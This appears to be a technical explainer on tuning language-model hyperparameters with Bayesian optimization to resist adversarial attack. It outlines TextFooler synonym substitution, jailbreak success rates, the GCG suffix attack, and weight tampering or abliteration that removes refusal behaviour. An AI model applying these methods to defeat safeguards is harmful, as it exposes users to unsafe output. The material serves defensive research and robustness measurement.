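# Bayesian optimization for making language models less vulnerable to adversarial attack

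## Attacks on text models and the settings that can be tuned

Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier experiments to choose which one to run next. It suits problems in which each experiment takes hours of computing and no known formula links the inputs to the result, such as hardening a language model against attack. Before training, an engineer has to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. A configuration is one complete choice of these settings, including the model's architecture if that can be changed. The only way to learn how well a configuration resists attack is to train the model, attack it and count the failures. Each such round is a trial, and published searches use between two dozen and a hundred trials.

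### One attack, and how to score it

A sentiment classifier labels a review positive or negative. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe one that correctly labeled this sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." When they replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", the classifier labeled the sentence positive, though a person would read both versions as the same complaint. The altered sentence is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, even though the meaning stays the same.

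TextFooler, the program that made this example, needs only the model's confidence scores, not access to its internals. It first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn and recording how much the score for the correct label drops. Then it takes the words in that order and looks up close synonyms for each, discarding those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining synonyms flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word. Ranking the words makes the attack much more effective. It reduced one classifier's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5%, compared with 68.3% when Jin and colleagues picked the words at random.

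That classifier was BERT, a widely used text model with 110 million parameters. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly, was 86.0%. The 11.5% is its adversarial accuracy, the share it still gets right after a stated attack has tried to change them. Attack success rate looks at the same event from the attacker's side. For a classifier, it is the share of originally correct answers that the attack manages to overturn:

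$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defenses for text classifiers, reports that an undefended model's accuracy fell from 93.36% on clean text to 6.59% under TextFooler, an attack success rate of 92.94%. The same model kept 38.00% accuracy under TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms. Adversarial accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

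Measuring a model's robustness to attack takes a lot of computing. On long film reviews, TextFooler queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per review, so scoring one trained model on the 1,000 reviews in Jin and colleagues' test takes over a million queries. The resulting score is also imperfect, because human judges gave the altered short reviews the original label only 92% of the time.

### Three threats

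Word substitution is one of many attacks that change the input to a classifier. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) groups these attacks by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. It also separates black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only query the model, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read its parameters. Spam and malware filters are the obvious targets. Every test input has a correct label, which helps the defender because a program can count the failures.

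Chat models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to elicit harmful answers. The attacker does not change the model, but looks for wording that gets past its training to refuse. There is no correct label for the reply, so a person or, usually, another model has to judge whether it is harmful. For jailbreaks, attack success rate means the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, measured a rate of about 98% on 50 well-known jailbreak prompts against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, with no added safeguards.

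The third threat arises once a developer publishes a model's weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Attackers can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, or they can edit the weights directly to remove the internal signal that refusals depend on, which is known as abliteration. Tampering can also be accidental, because fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens the safeguards. Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models and scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while preserving at least nine-tenths of the model's result on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

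A defense against one of these threats may not help against the others. Training a classifier to resist synonym substitution does not teach it to refuse requests, and a chat model that refuses every known jailbreak may stop refusing after brief fine-tuning.

### Training against the attacker

The standard defense for classifiers is adversarial training: attack the model while it is learning, and train it on the attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. They worked with image classifiers, but the formula is general. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

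$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is one training input, and $y_i$ is its correct label. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is. The attacker may add to each input any change $\delta_i$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, which for images usually means shifting each pixel by no more than a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

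Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step from an input $x$ with label $y$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM moves every number by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

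$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is their main reason for treating PGD as a reasonable approximation of the strongest attack that uses gradients.

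None of this carries over directly to text, because text is discrete. No word lies 1% of the way from "totally" to "fully", so a gradient step from one word generally doesn't land on another word. One could run a substitution search like TextFooler's inside the training loop, but that takes hundreds of queries for each example. Most methods instead perturb the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

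However, the model then trains on inputs that no attacker could type. Wang and Lin mention this mismatch as a common explanation for the limited success of such methods. In their results, PGD training raised BERT's adversarial accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.59% to 8.73% on a standard set of film-review sentences. On three datasets, it made training a similar model four to ten times slower. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) reduces the mismatch by confining the perturbed embedding to the region spanned by a word's synonyms. Jin and colleagues instead added finished TextFooler examples to the training set and trained BERT again, which raised adversarial accuracy on film reviews only from 11.5% to 18.7%.

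### What there is to tune

Every method above has numerical settings that someone has to choose. The optimizer settings for ordinary training are the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Regularization discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. Dropout does this by switching off random parts of the network during training, weight decay by pulling weights towards zero, and label smoothing by making the target labels slightly less certain. Adversarial training adds more settings, chiefly the number of attack steps, their size and the largest change allowed.

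For large models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds further settings. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones, called the adapter. One setting, the rank, determines the adapter's size, and another scales its effect. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that robustness fell in some training sequences with LoRA and rose in others. The last group of settings is the model's architecture, which includes the number of layers, their width and how they connect. There is some reason to expect architecture to affect robustness, since Mądry and colleagues found that image networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images.

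The table gives typical values, including BERT settings from the paper on *FireBERT*, a set of hardened text classifiers (Mein, Hartman and Morris, 2020), and LoRA settings from *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025).

| Group | Settings | Published values | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | learning rate, batch size, epochs | 0.00002; 32; 5 | Mein and colleagues |
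| Regularization | dropout, weight decay | 0.3; 0.0001 | *Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* |
| Adversarial training | attack steps, step size, largest change | 5; 0.03; 1 | Wang and Lin |
| LoRA adapter | rank, scaling | 8; 16 | *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* |
| Architecture | layers, units per layer | 2; 100 | *Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* |

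Researchers seldom choose these values for robustness. Wang and Lin picked each learning rate from three candidates by its accuracy on clean validation data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes tuning the learning rate on the base model without adversarial training, then reusing it for the adversarial runs. Reusing the rate is a sensible way to reduce computation, but it assumes that the best setting for clean text is also a good one under attack. A search that scores robustness directly would test that assumption.

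### Ways to search, and the evidence so far

Grid search tries every combination from a fixed list of values for each setting. The number of combinations grows quickly as settings are added, and six settings with five values each make 15,625 configurations. Random search draws configurations at random from the permitted ranges until the budget runs out. Evolutionary search keeps the best configurations found so far, alters or recombines them, and tests the results. Bayesian optimization fits a fast predictive model, the surrogate, to past trials and uses its predictions to choose the next configuration.

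Few studies have used Bayesian optimization to make a text model more robust. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) suggest it in one sentence of their review, *Adversarial natural language processing*, as a way to find less vulnerable configurations, but they cite no study that had done so. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct example in *INSEP*, which presents a defense against abliteration. They tuned their own defense and four rivals on one 7-billion-parameter chat model, running 100 trials for each with a Bayesian method from the open-source tuning library Optuna. The best configuration of their defense scored 0.949 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 0.864 at the default settings. That score comes from a single training run, so some of the gain may be luck.

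Abdulkadir also used Optuna, but to tune the system prompts and content filter around a frozen chat model. The search covered 48 possible configurations. Optuna found settings about as good as the best from a full grid search, with what Abdulkadir describes as roughly a tenth of the evaluations. Most of that saving came from doing less testing rather than from the search method, since Optuna ran 24 trials, half the grid, and each trial used 10 prompts per dataset instead of 50. Rescoring the five finalists on the full sets brings the total to about a fifth of the grid's. The search could only choose among the defenses it was given, and many of the configurations still let through around 90% of the jailbreaks.

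Attackers can use the same tools. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 Optuna trials for each of their attacks on each model. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) uses Bayesian optimization to search for the adversarial text itself.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. Some comes from text models tuned by other means: evolutionary searches over architectures, settings that researchers varied by hand, and random search, which Mein and colleagues used to tune their defenses against TextFooler. Their best classifier for sentence pairs scored 80.0% on stored adversarial examples and 31.6% on new attacks that TextFooler generated against it, though the test samples differed. Other evidence comes from image classifiers, the subject of *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (2023), but these results may not carry over to text.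 An attacker can run PGD directly on pixels, so an image model trains against much the same attack it will later face. A text model trained on perturbed embeddings faces an attacker who swaps words, so the best step size for perturbing embeddings may be a poor guide to defending against word swaps.

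## How Bayesian optimization picks the next configuration

Bayesian optimization takes seconds or minutes to choose the next trial, usually far less time than the trial itself takes. It takes this extra time so that it needs fewer trials. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, puts the typical limit at a few hundred evaluations. Each evaluation returns a score but no gradient to show how to change the settings. For example, running TextFooler on a trained classifier measures its adversarial accuracy but doesn't show whether a slightly higher learning rate would have raised it.

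The search runs in a loop:

1. Run a few trials with configurations drawn at random.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Find the configuration with the highest value of the acquisition function, the rule that rates how useful a trial there would be. This step is cheap because it needs only the surrogate's predictions.
4. Train that configuration, attack the model and record the score.
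5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

At the end, the engineer can take the configuration with the best recorded score or the one with the best predicted score. The two can differ when scores are noisy.

### Predicting the score of an untried configuration

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the scores of all configurations as jointly normal random quantities, and it assumes that similar configurations have strongly correlated scores. A function called the kernel sets the strength of that correlation. For a single setting $x$, the squared-exponential kernel is

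$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the prior standard deviation, or how far scores are likely to lie from their average before any trial has run. The length scale $\ell$ controls how quickly the correlation between scores fades with the distance between configurations. The correlation is 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three.

After $N$ trials, the surrogate's prediction for an untried configuration $x$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. *Beyond Objective-Based Improvement* (2026) gives the formulas in a form that allows for noise. With a constant prior mean $m$, they are:

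$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m\mathbf{1})$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}$ holds the $N$ recorded scores, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The vector $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each configuration already tried, and the $N \times N$ matrix $K$ holds the kernel values among the tried configurations. The noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ describes how much the score would vary if the engineer repeated a trial. The term $\sigma_n^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, adds this variance to the diagonal of $K$.

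The mean starts at $m$ and moves towards the scores of nearby trials. The inverse matrix keeps two neighboring trials from counting as two independent pieces of evidence. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks as trials accumulate near $x$. The scores $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the surrogate's uncertainty depends only on where the trials were.

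### Expected improvement

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment in which the engineer has one trial left and will then use the best configuration found. Suppose the best score so far is $y^*$. If the last trial scores higher, the gain is the difference. If it scores lower, the gain is zero, because the engineer keeps the earlier configuration. Expected improvement is the average of this gain over the surrogate's prediction. For a Gaussian process it has a closed form, which *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives as

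$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \left(\mu(x)-y^*\right)\Phi(Z) + \sigma(x)\,\varphi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu(x)-y^*}{\sigma(x)}$$

$Z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the predicted score exceeds the best score so far. $\Phi(Z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $Z$, which here equals the chance that the trial sets a new best. $\varphi(Z)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $Z$. Expected improvement rises with both the predicted score and its uncertainty, so the optimizer may try a configuration with a lower predicted score if that prediction is more uncertain.

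### A worked example with the learning rate

Suppose an engineer is tuning only the learning rate of a classifier. Useful learning rates span several powers of ten, so the input $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the rate. In the two trials run so far, the adversarial accuracy was 0.30 at $x=-5$ and 0.50 at $x=-4$. The prior mean is 0.40, the prior standard deviation is 0.10, the length scale is 1, and there is no noise.

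Take $x=-3$ first. Its kernel value is 0.00607 with the trial at $-4$ and 0.00135 with the more distant one at $-5$. Multiplying the inverse of $K$ by the two deviations from the prior mean, $-0.10$ and $+0.10$, gives weights of $-25.4$ and $+25.4$. The predicted score is therefore

$$\mu(-3) = 0.40 + 25.4\,(0.00607-0.00135) \approx 0.520$$

The variance falls from 0.0100 to 0.0055, so the standard deviation is 0.074. The best score so far is 0.50, so $Z$ is about 0.27 and the expected improvement is $0.012+0.028$, or about 0.040. More than two-thirds of that comes from the second term, which reflects uncertainty.

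| $x$ | Predicted adversarial accuracy | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.280 | 0.074 | 0.00003 |
| −4.5 | 0.400 | 0.017 | practically zero |
| −3 | 0.520 | 0.074 | 0.040 |

The point halfway between the two trials is hardly worth trying, since the surrogate predicts a score of about 0.40 there with little uncertainty. The prediction at $-6$ is as uncertain as the one at $-3$, but the trend in the scores suggests a worse result at $-6$. Of these three candidates, the search therefore picks $-3$. If it could pick any value, it would choose a point slightly closer to the two trials, at about $-3.35$, where the expected improvement is 0.047.

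An older acquisition function, probability of improvement, uses only $\Phi(Z)$, the chance of setting a new best. It would select a point right next to $-4$. At $-3.9$, for example, the surrogate gives a 98% chance of beating 0.50 but an average gain of only 0.014. The chance at $-3$ is 61%. Expected improvement also accounts for the size of the gain, so it can select a point with a lower chance of improvement if the average gain is larger.

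At $x=-3$ the learning rate is 0.001, fifty times the rate that Mein and colleagues used for BERT. Training may well diverge at that rate, meaning that the loss grows or stalls instead of falling. The two earlier trials gave no evidence of this, and the surrogate only extended a rising curve. If training does diverge, the effect on the surrogate depends on the score that the engineer's program records.

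If the program crashes, the trial may leave no score. Optuna ignores failed trials when it chooses later ones, so the search can return to the same region and fail again. If training finishes but produces a model that labels every review positive, the score is misleading. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, that model has an adversarial accuracy of 0.50, because no change of wording alters its answer, and it would tie with the best trial so far.

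The engineer could instead record a diverged run as zero. This steers the search away from $-3$, but it also distorts the predictions nearby, because a smooth kernel cannot represent a sudden drop. At $x=-3.5$ the predicted accuracy falls from 0.542 to 0.285, with a standard deviation of only 0.013, although nobody has run a trial there. At $-2$ the surrogate predicts an impossible accuracy of about $-0.04$. The next trial lands near $-4.2$, and the search may never test $-3.5$, which could have been the best learning rate.

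Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, argued that the squared-exponential kernel's curves are unrealistically smooth for practical problems. They recommended the Matérn 5/2 kernel, whose curves can be rougher. They also warned against trusting a single estimate of the kernel's parameters. In the example, shortening the length scale from 1 to 0.3 pulls the prediction at $-3$ back to 0.400 and reduces the expected improvement from 0.040 to 0.008, and two trials are too few to show which length scale is right. A search over five settings has eight parameters to estimate: a length scale for each setting, plus the prior mean, the prior standard deviation and the noise. Snoek and colleagues therefore averaged expected improvement over many plausible values of these parameters, which worked better on their test problems than using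 one best estimate.

### Noisy scores

A robustness score is noisy for at least two reasons. Training the same configuration with a different random seed gives a different model, and a trial usually attacks only a sample of the test inputs. With 100 inputs and a true adversarial accuracy near 0.50, the sampling error alone has a standard deviation of 0.05.

Putting that figure into the worked example changes the surrogate's estimates even for configurations that have already been tested. The configuration at $-4$ scored 0.50, but the surrogate now estimates its true accuracy at 0.461, with a standard deviation of 0.043, because part of the high score was probably luck. The prediction at $-3$ falls from 0.520 to 0.473.

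Noise also makes expected improvement less reliable. The formula compares each candidate with the best score so far, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. Expected improvement at a configuration already tried is zero when there is no noise, since repeating the trial has no value, but when there is noise, a repeat may be the most useful trial to run. *Thinking inside the box* (2022), a tutorial on Bayesian optimization, notes that more sophisticated acquisition functions outperform expected improvement when evaluations are noisy.

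The knowledge gradient, an acquisition function that Frazier describes in detail, measures how much a trial is likely to raise the surrogate's highest predicted score anywhere in the search space, not just at the configuration tested. It can therefore assign value to repeating a configuration, or to a trial that scores badly but shows that another region is better. It requires more computation because, for each candidate, it simulates possible outcomes and refits the surrogate to each one. Other acquisition functions handle constraints or several objectives at once.

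### Categories, conditional settings and many dimensions

A Gaussian process needs a distance between configurations, but some settings don't provide one. For example, the choice between PGD training and adding pre-generated adversarial examples to the training set has no natural order or scale. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) compares search methods and, for those based on Gaussian processes, gives each category its own column, with a one for the chosen category and zeros elsewhere. This encoding places all categories equally far apart, even if two of them behave almost alike, and it is too simple for architectures.

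Conditional settings apply only when another setting has a certain value. The PGD step size, for instance, matters only if the model trains with PGD. *Application of Stochastic Control Algorithms* (2024), a thesis on tuning a particle accelerator, suggests fitting separate Gaussian processes for conditional settings. Each process is then fitted to fewer trials, which is a problem when the whole search has only thirty.

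Bayesian optimization also works less well when there are many settings to tune. According to Frazier, most successful applications tune no more than about 20. An engineer might easily tune a dozen for a robust text model, from the learning rate to the number of layers. With only a few dozen trials, most of that space is far from any configuration tried, so the surrogate predicts roughly the prior mean there and gives little basis for choosing between candidates.

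Expected improvement then becomes flat over large regions, which makes its peak hard to find. The worked example shows the effect in one dimension, where the value at $-4.5$ is about $10^{-11}$. An optimizer that starts there has almost no slope to follow. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* shows that the flat regions grow as dimensions are added while the number of trials stays the same. A simple remedy is to maximize the logarithm of expected improvement, which has its peak in the same place but keeps a usable slope. According to *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024), Optuna's Gaussian-process sampler and BoTorch, another widely used library, both do this. Taking the logarithm doesn't give the surrogate any more information.

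### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The main Bayesian method in Optuna is the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which copes more easily with categories and conditional settings. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains how it differs from a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process models the score that a given configuration will get. TPE models which configurations tend to appear among the good scores and which among the rest. With Optuna's default values, it works as follows:

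1. Run ten trials at random.
2. Sort all the trials by score. The best tenth, up to a maximum of 25 trials, form the good group.
3. Estimate how densely the good configurations fill each part of the search space, and call this density $l(x)$. For a numerical setting, TPE places a bell curve around each good trial and adds one very broad curve that covers the whole range.
4. Estimate a density $g(x)$ for the remaining trials in the same way.
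5. Draw 24 candidates from $l(x)$.
6. Run the candidate with the highest ratio $l(x)/g(x)$, add its score to the record and return to step 2.

The ratio has a precise meaning. Let $\gamma$ be the share of trials in the good group and $y^{\gamma}$ the score that separates the groups. When higher scores are better, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a new configuration $x$ would score above the threshold:

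$$P\left(y \ge y^{\gamma} \mid x\right) = \frac{\gamma\, l(x)}{\gamma\, l(x) + (1-\gamma)\, g(x)}$$

A candidate's probability of joining the good group rises with $l(x)/g(x)$, so ranking candidates by this ratio also ranks them by that probability. With $\gamma=0.1$, a candidate with a ratio of 5 has a 36% chance. Watanabe points out that TPE's rule is a form of probability of improvement, and it tends to search close to configurations that have already done well. However, its threshold is lower than the best score, and the broad curve in $l(x)$ means that some candidates still come from elsewhere.

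TPE doesn't need a measure of distance between categories. It gives most of a trial's weight to the category that the trial used and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Watanabe found that some spreading is essential, because versions without it got stuck on one category and almost never ranked among the best.

The "tree" in TPE's name comes from conditional settings. *Auto-WEKA* (2012), which presents a system for choosing a classifier together with its hyperparameters, describes how TPE gives each setting its own density and arranges the settings in a tree, where each branch depends on the choice above it. To rate a configuration, TPE starts at the root and follows only the branches that the configuration uses. A trial without PGD therefore adds nothing to the estimate for the PGD step size and needs no placeholder value for it.

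Treating every setting separately can favor poor combinations. Suppose a high learning rate works well with few epochs and a low one with many. Separate densities record that both rates and both epoch counts appear among the good trials, so they also favor a high rate with many epochs, which may be poor. Joint densities avoid this by keeping the settings of each trial together. In Watanabe's tests on 51 benchmark functions, with 200 trials per search, joint densities nearly always did better. Optuna made them the default for single-objective searches in version 5.0, and an experimental option extends them to conditional settings. Watanabe's tests included no conditional settings, so they don't measure how well joint densities handle them, although the method is named for that feature.

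Gaussian processes often find better configurations than TPE on problems that suit them. Snoek and colleagues reported that theirs found the minimum of a standard two-dimensional test function in fewer than half as many evaluations as TPE. In Watanabe's comparison, a refined Gaussian-process method called HEBO beat an improved version of TPE, except on problems with 30 dimensions. On those problems, HEBO took 2.5 hours to choose 200 configurations, or about 45 seconds each. That would slow the search considerably if a trial took a few seconds, but it hardly matters when each trial involves training and attacking a language model.

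### Two searches for accuracy in language processing

Researchers have applied these methods to text for more than a decade, usually only to improve accuracy. *Bayesian Optimization of Text Representations* (2015) used TPE to choose how to turn documents into inputs for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The search covered the length of the word sequences to count, how to weight the counts, whether to drop very common words, and the strength of regularization, among other settings. The tuned linear models were competitive with more elaborate neural networks of the time on topic and sentiment classification, but the paper did not test them against adversarial attacks.

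In *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) tuned the rank, scaling factor, batch size, learning rate and dropout rate for LoRA, which adds small adapters to a large model. The permitted values make 45,360 combinations, and each search ran 30 trials, fewer than one for every thousand combinations.

One method gives the surrogate model background knowledge by writing each configuration as a short text that lists the settings and explains what each one does and how they interact. A frozen 7-billion-parameter language model turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small trainable layer reshapes those numbers so that configurations with similar scores lie close together. A Gaussian process with a Matérn 5/2 kernel then predicts the scores, and the method uses expected improvement to pick the next configuration. Each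 trial trains on a random 10% of the data to save time. Across configurations, scores from these trials correlated with scores from full training at 0.87 for mathematics and 0.94 for programming.

The table shows the percentage of problems that LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, solved in two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH) and two programming sets (HumanEval and MBPP). Every search had 30 trials.

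| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings from earlier work, no search | 41.47 | 5.24 | 16.31 | 35.47 |
| Random search | 59.14 | 10.51 | 23.17 | 36.77 |
| Optuna (TPE) | 54.13 | 10.50 | 27.44 | 38.62 |
| Standard Bayesian optimization | 57.32 | 11.42 | 20.12 | 35.19 |
| Bayesian optimization with learned features | 59.51 | 11.88 | 26.83 | 37.83 |
| Language-guided search | 62.93 | 12.88 | 30.49 | 42.59 |

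The language-guided search improved the GSM8K score by 21.46 percentage points over the earlier settings. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which started from higher scores, gained less (4.17 and 3.26 points). Baek and colleagues appear to have scored the trials on the same benchmarks they used for the final results. That would inflate every search's gain over the untuned settings, though it shouldn't favor one search over another.

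Most of the GSM8K gain came from searching at all, since random search achieved 17.67 of the 21.46 points. Random search also beat standard Bayesian optimization on three of the four benchmarks. Compared with Optuna, it did clearly better on GSM8K, practically tied on MATH and did worse on the two programming sets. Standard Bayesian optimization scored slightly below the untuned settings on MBPP. The table has one score per method and benchmark, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Optuna may have been at a disadvantage because Baek and colleagues used its default settings, which modeled each hyperparameter separately before version 5.0.

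With the language model's raw output and no trainable layer, the search reached only 47.76% on GSM8K, well below random search, and hardly varied the learning rate. Adding the trainable layer raised the score to 53.98%, and adding the written explanations raised it to 61.41%. The best settings depended on the model. Those found for Qwen2.5-7B gave LLaMA2-7B a score of 32.68%, worse than no tuning. Copying settings from a different model family is therefore risky for an engineer who wants a robust model, even without an attack.

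### When random search does as well

Random search is hard to beat when good configurations are common. If 5% of the search space is good enough, the chance that $n$ random trials include at least one such configuration is $1-0.95^n$, which is 79% for 30 trials and 95% for 60, however many settings there are. A more sophisticated method can help only by finding a better configuration or by finding a good enough one in fewer trials.

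A small budget gives Bayesian optimization few results to learn from. Optuna chooses its first ten configurations at random by default, so ten of the 24 trials in Abdulkadir's search of chat-model safeguards would have been random if it used that default. The group of configurations that TPE treats as good contains only one after ten trials and three after 24. A Gaussian process with several length scales to estimate also has little data to work with.

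Noise further reduces Bayesian optimization's advantage over random search. When two runs of the same configuration differ as much as runs of different configurations, the scores give the surrogate little information, and the highest score is mostly due to luck. Discrete settings and abrupt failures also make the surrogate's predictions less reliable. Random search doesn't use a surrogate and can run all its trials at once, whereas Bayesian optimization chooses best when it can wait for each result.

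A search for a robust text model often has only a few dozen trials, noisy attack results and several categorical choices, all of which make Bayesian optimization harder. The method is easier to justify with around a hundred trials, the number Brugere and colleagues used for each defense, and a handful of settings that change the score smoothly. With a smaller budget, it should be compared with a random search of the same size, because an improvement over default settings doesn't show that the surrogate helped.

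## Measuring robustness inside the search

Bayesian optimization and random search both pick a configuration with a high score, so the choice can only be as good as the score. Clean accuracy is fairly easy to measure, since a random sample of test inputs may put it too high or too low, but a larger sample reduces the error. Adversarial accuracy has a further error that always makes the model look better than it is, because an attack can fail on an input even though some other allowed change would have worked. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) compares this to looking for bugs in software, where finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

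For a configuration $c$ and a fixed set of test inputs, the measured score has two parts:

$$A_{\text{measured}}(c) = A_{\text{worst}}(c) + M(c)$$

$A_{\text{worst}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. $M$ is the share that some allowed change would flip but the attack missed. Since $M$ is never negative, the measured score is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Testing on more inputs reduces the sampling error but does not change $M$.

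For text, $M$ can be large. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and the attacker has five options at each position, including the original word. The sentence then has $5^{20}$ possible versions, or about 95 trillion. TextFooler and similar attacks rank the words once and change each at most once. Such an attack covers only 81 of those versions, according to the formula in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*.

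### What moves the score

An engineer has to fix the details of the attack before the search starts, and these details can affect which configuration the search selects. Wang and Lin tested FreeLB, a form of adversarial training on word embeddings, with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Under the TextFooler attack, FreeLB scored 6.43% on film-review sentences, slightly below the undefended model's 7.80%. Under the TextBugger attack, it scored 36.90%, well above the undefended model's 31.52%. A search choosing between these two models would therefore have selected FreeLB only if it used TextBugger.

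The engineer also cannot just pick the stronger of the two attacks, because which one is stronger depends on the data. TextFooler was much stronger on the film reviews, but TextBugger was stronger on SciTail, a set of science statements, where it reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 32.22%, compared with 44.45% under TextFooler.

Measured robustness also depends on which synonyms the attack may use. Against one BERT news classifier, the Bayesian attack from *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* succeeded on 77.4% of texts when it took synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, 70.8% when it took them from the database HowNet, and 96.0% when it used words with similar embeddings. The query budget may also have varied, so the synonym source may not explain the whole difference. A strict similarity threshold raises adversarial accuracy by leaving the attacker fewer words,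 while a loose one allows changes that alter the text's meaning, so the original label may no longer be correct.

A limit on queries also raises the score, since an attack that runs out of queries counts as a failure. One evolutionary attack needed 65,860 queries per text on average against the same news classifier. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it would rarely have finished, and the classifier would have looked robust.

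Small implementation choices change an attack's measured success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues tested GCG, a jailbreak that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model starts to comply. Against the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable setups. Storing the model's weights at lower precision alone reduced the rate from 77% to 71%. An engineer who does this to save memory during a search should retest the chosen configuration at full precision.

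### Seeds and judges for chat models

Chat models produce noisier scores than classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on harmless questions and answers, which often weakens a model's safeguards. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 150 saved models. They then sent each one 440 unsafe requests and used an automated judge to count how many it fulfilled.

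In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after four epochs with identical data and settings, depending on the seed. A search that ran this configuration once could have ranked it well or badly by luck.

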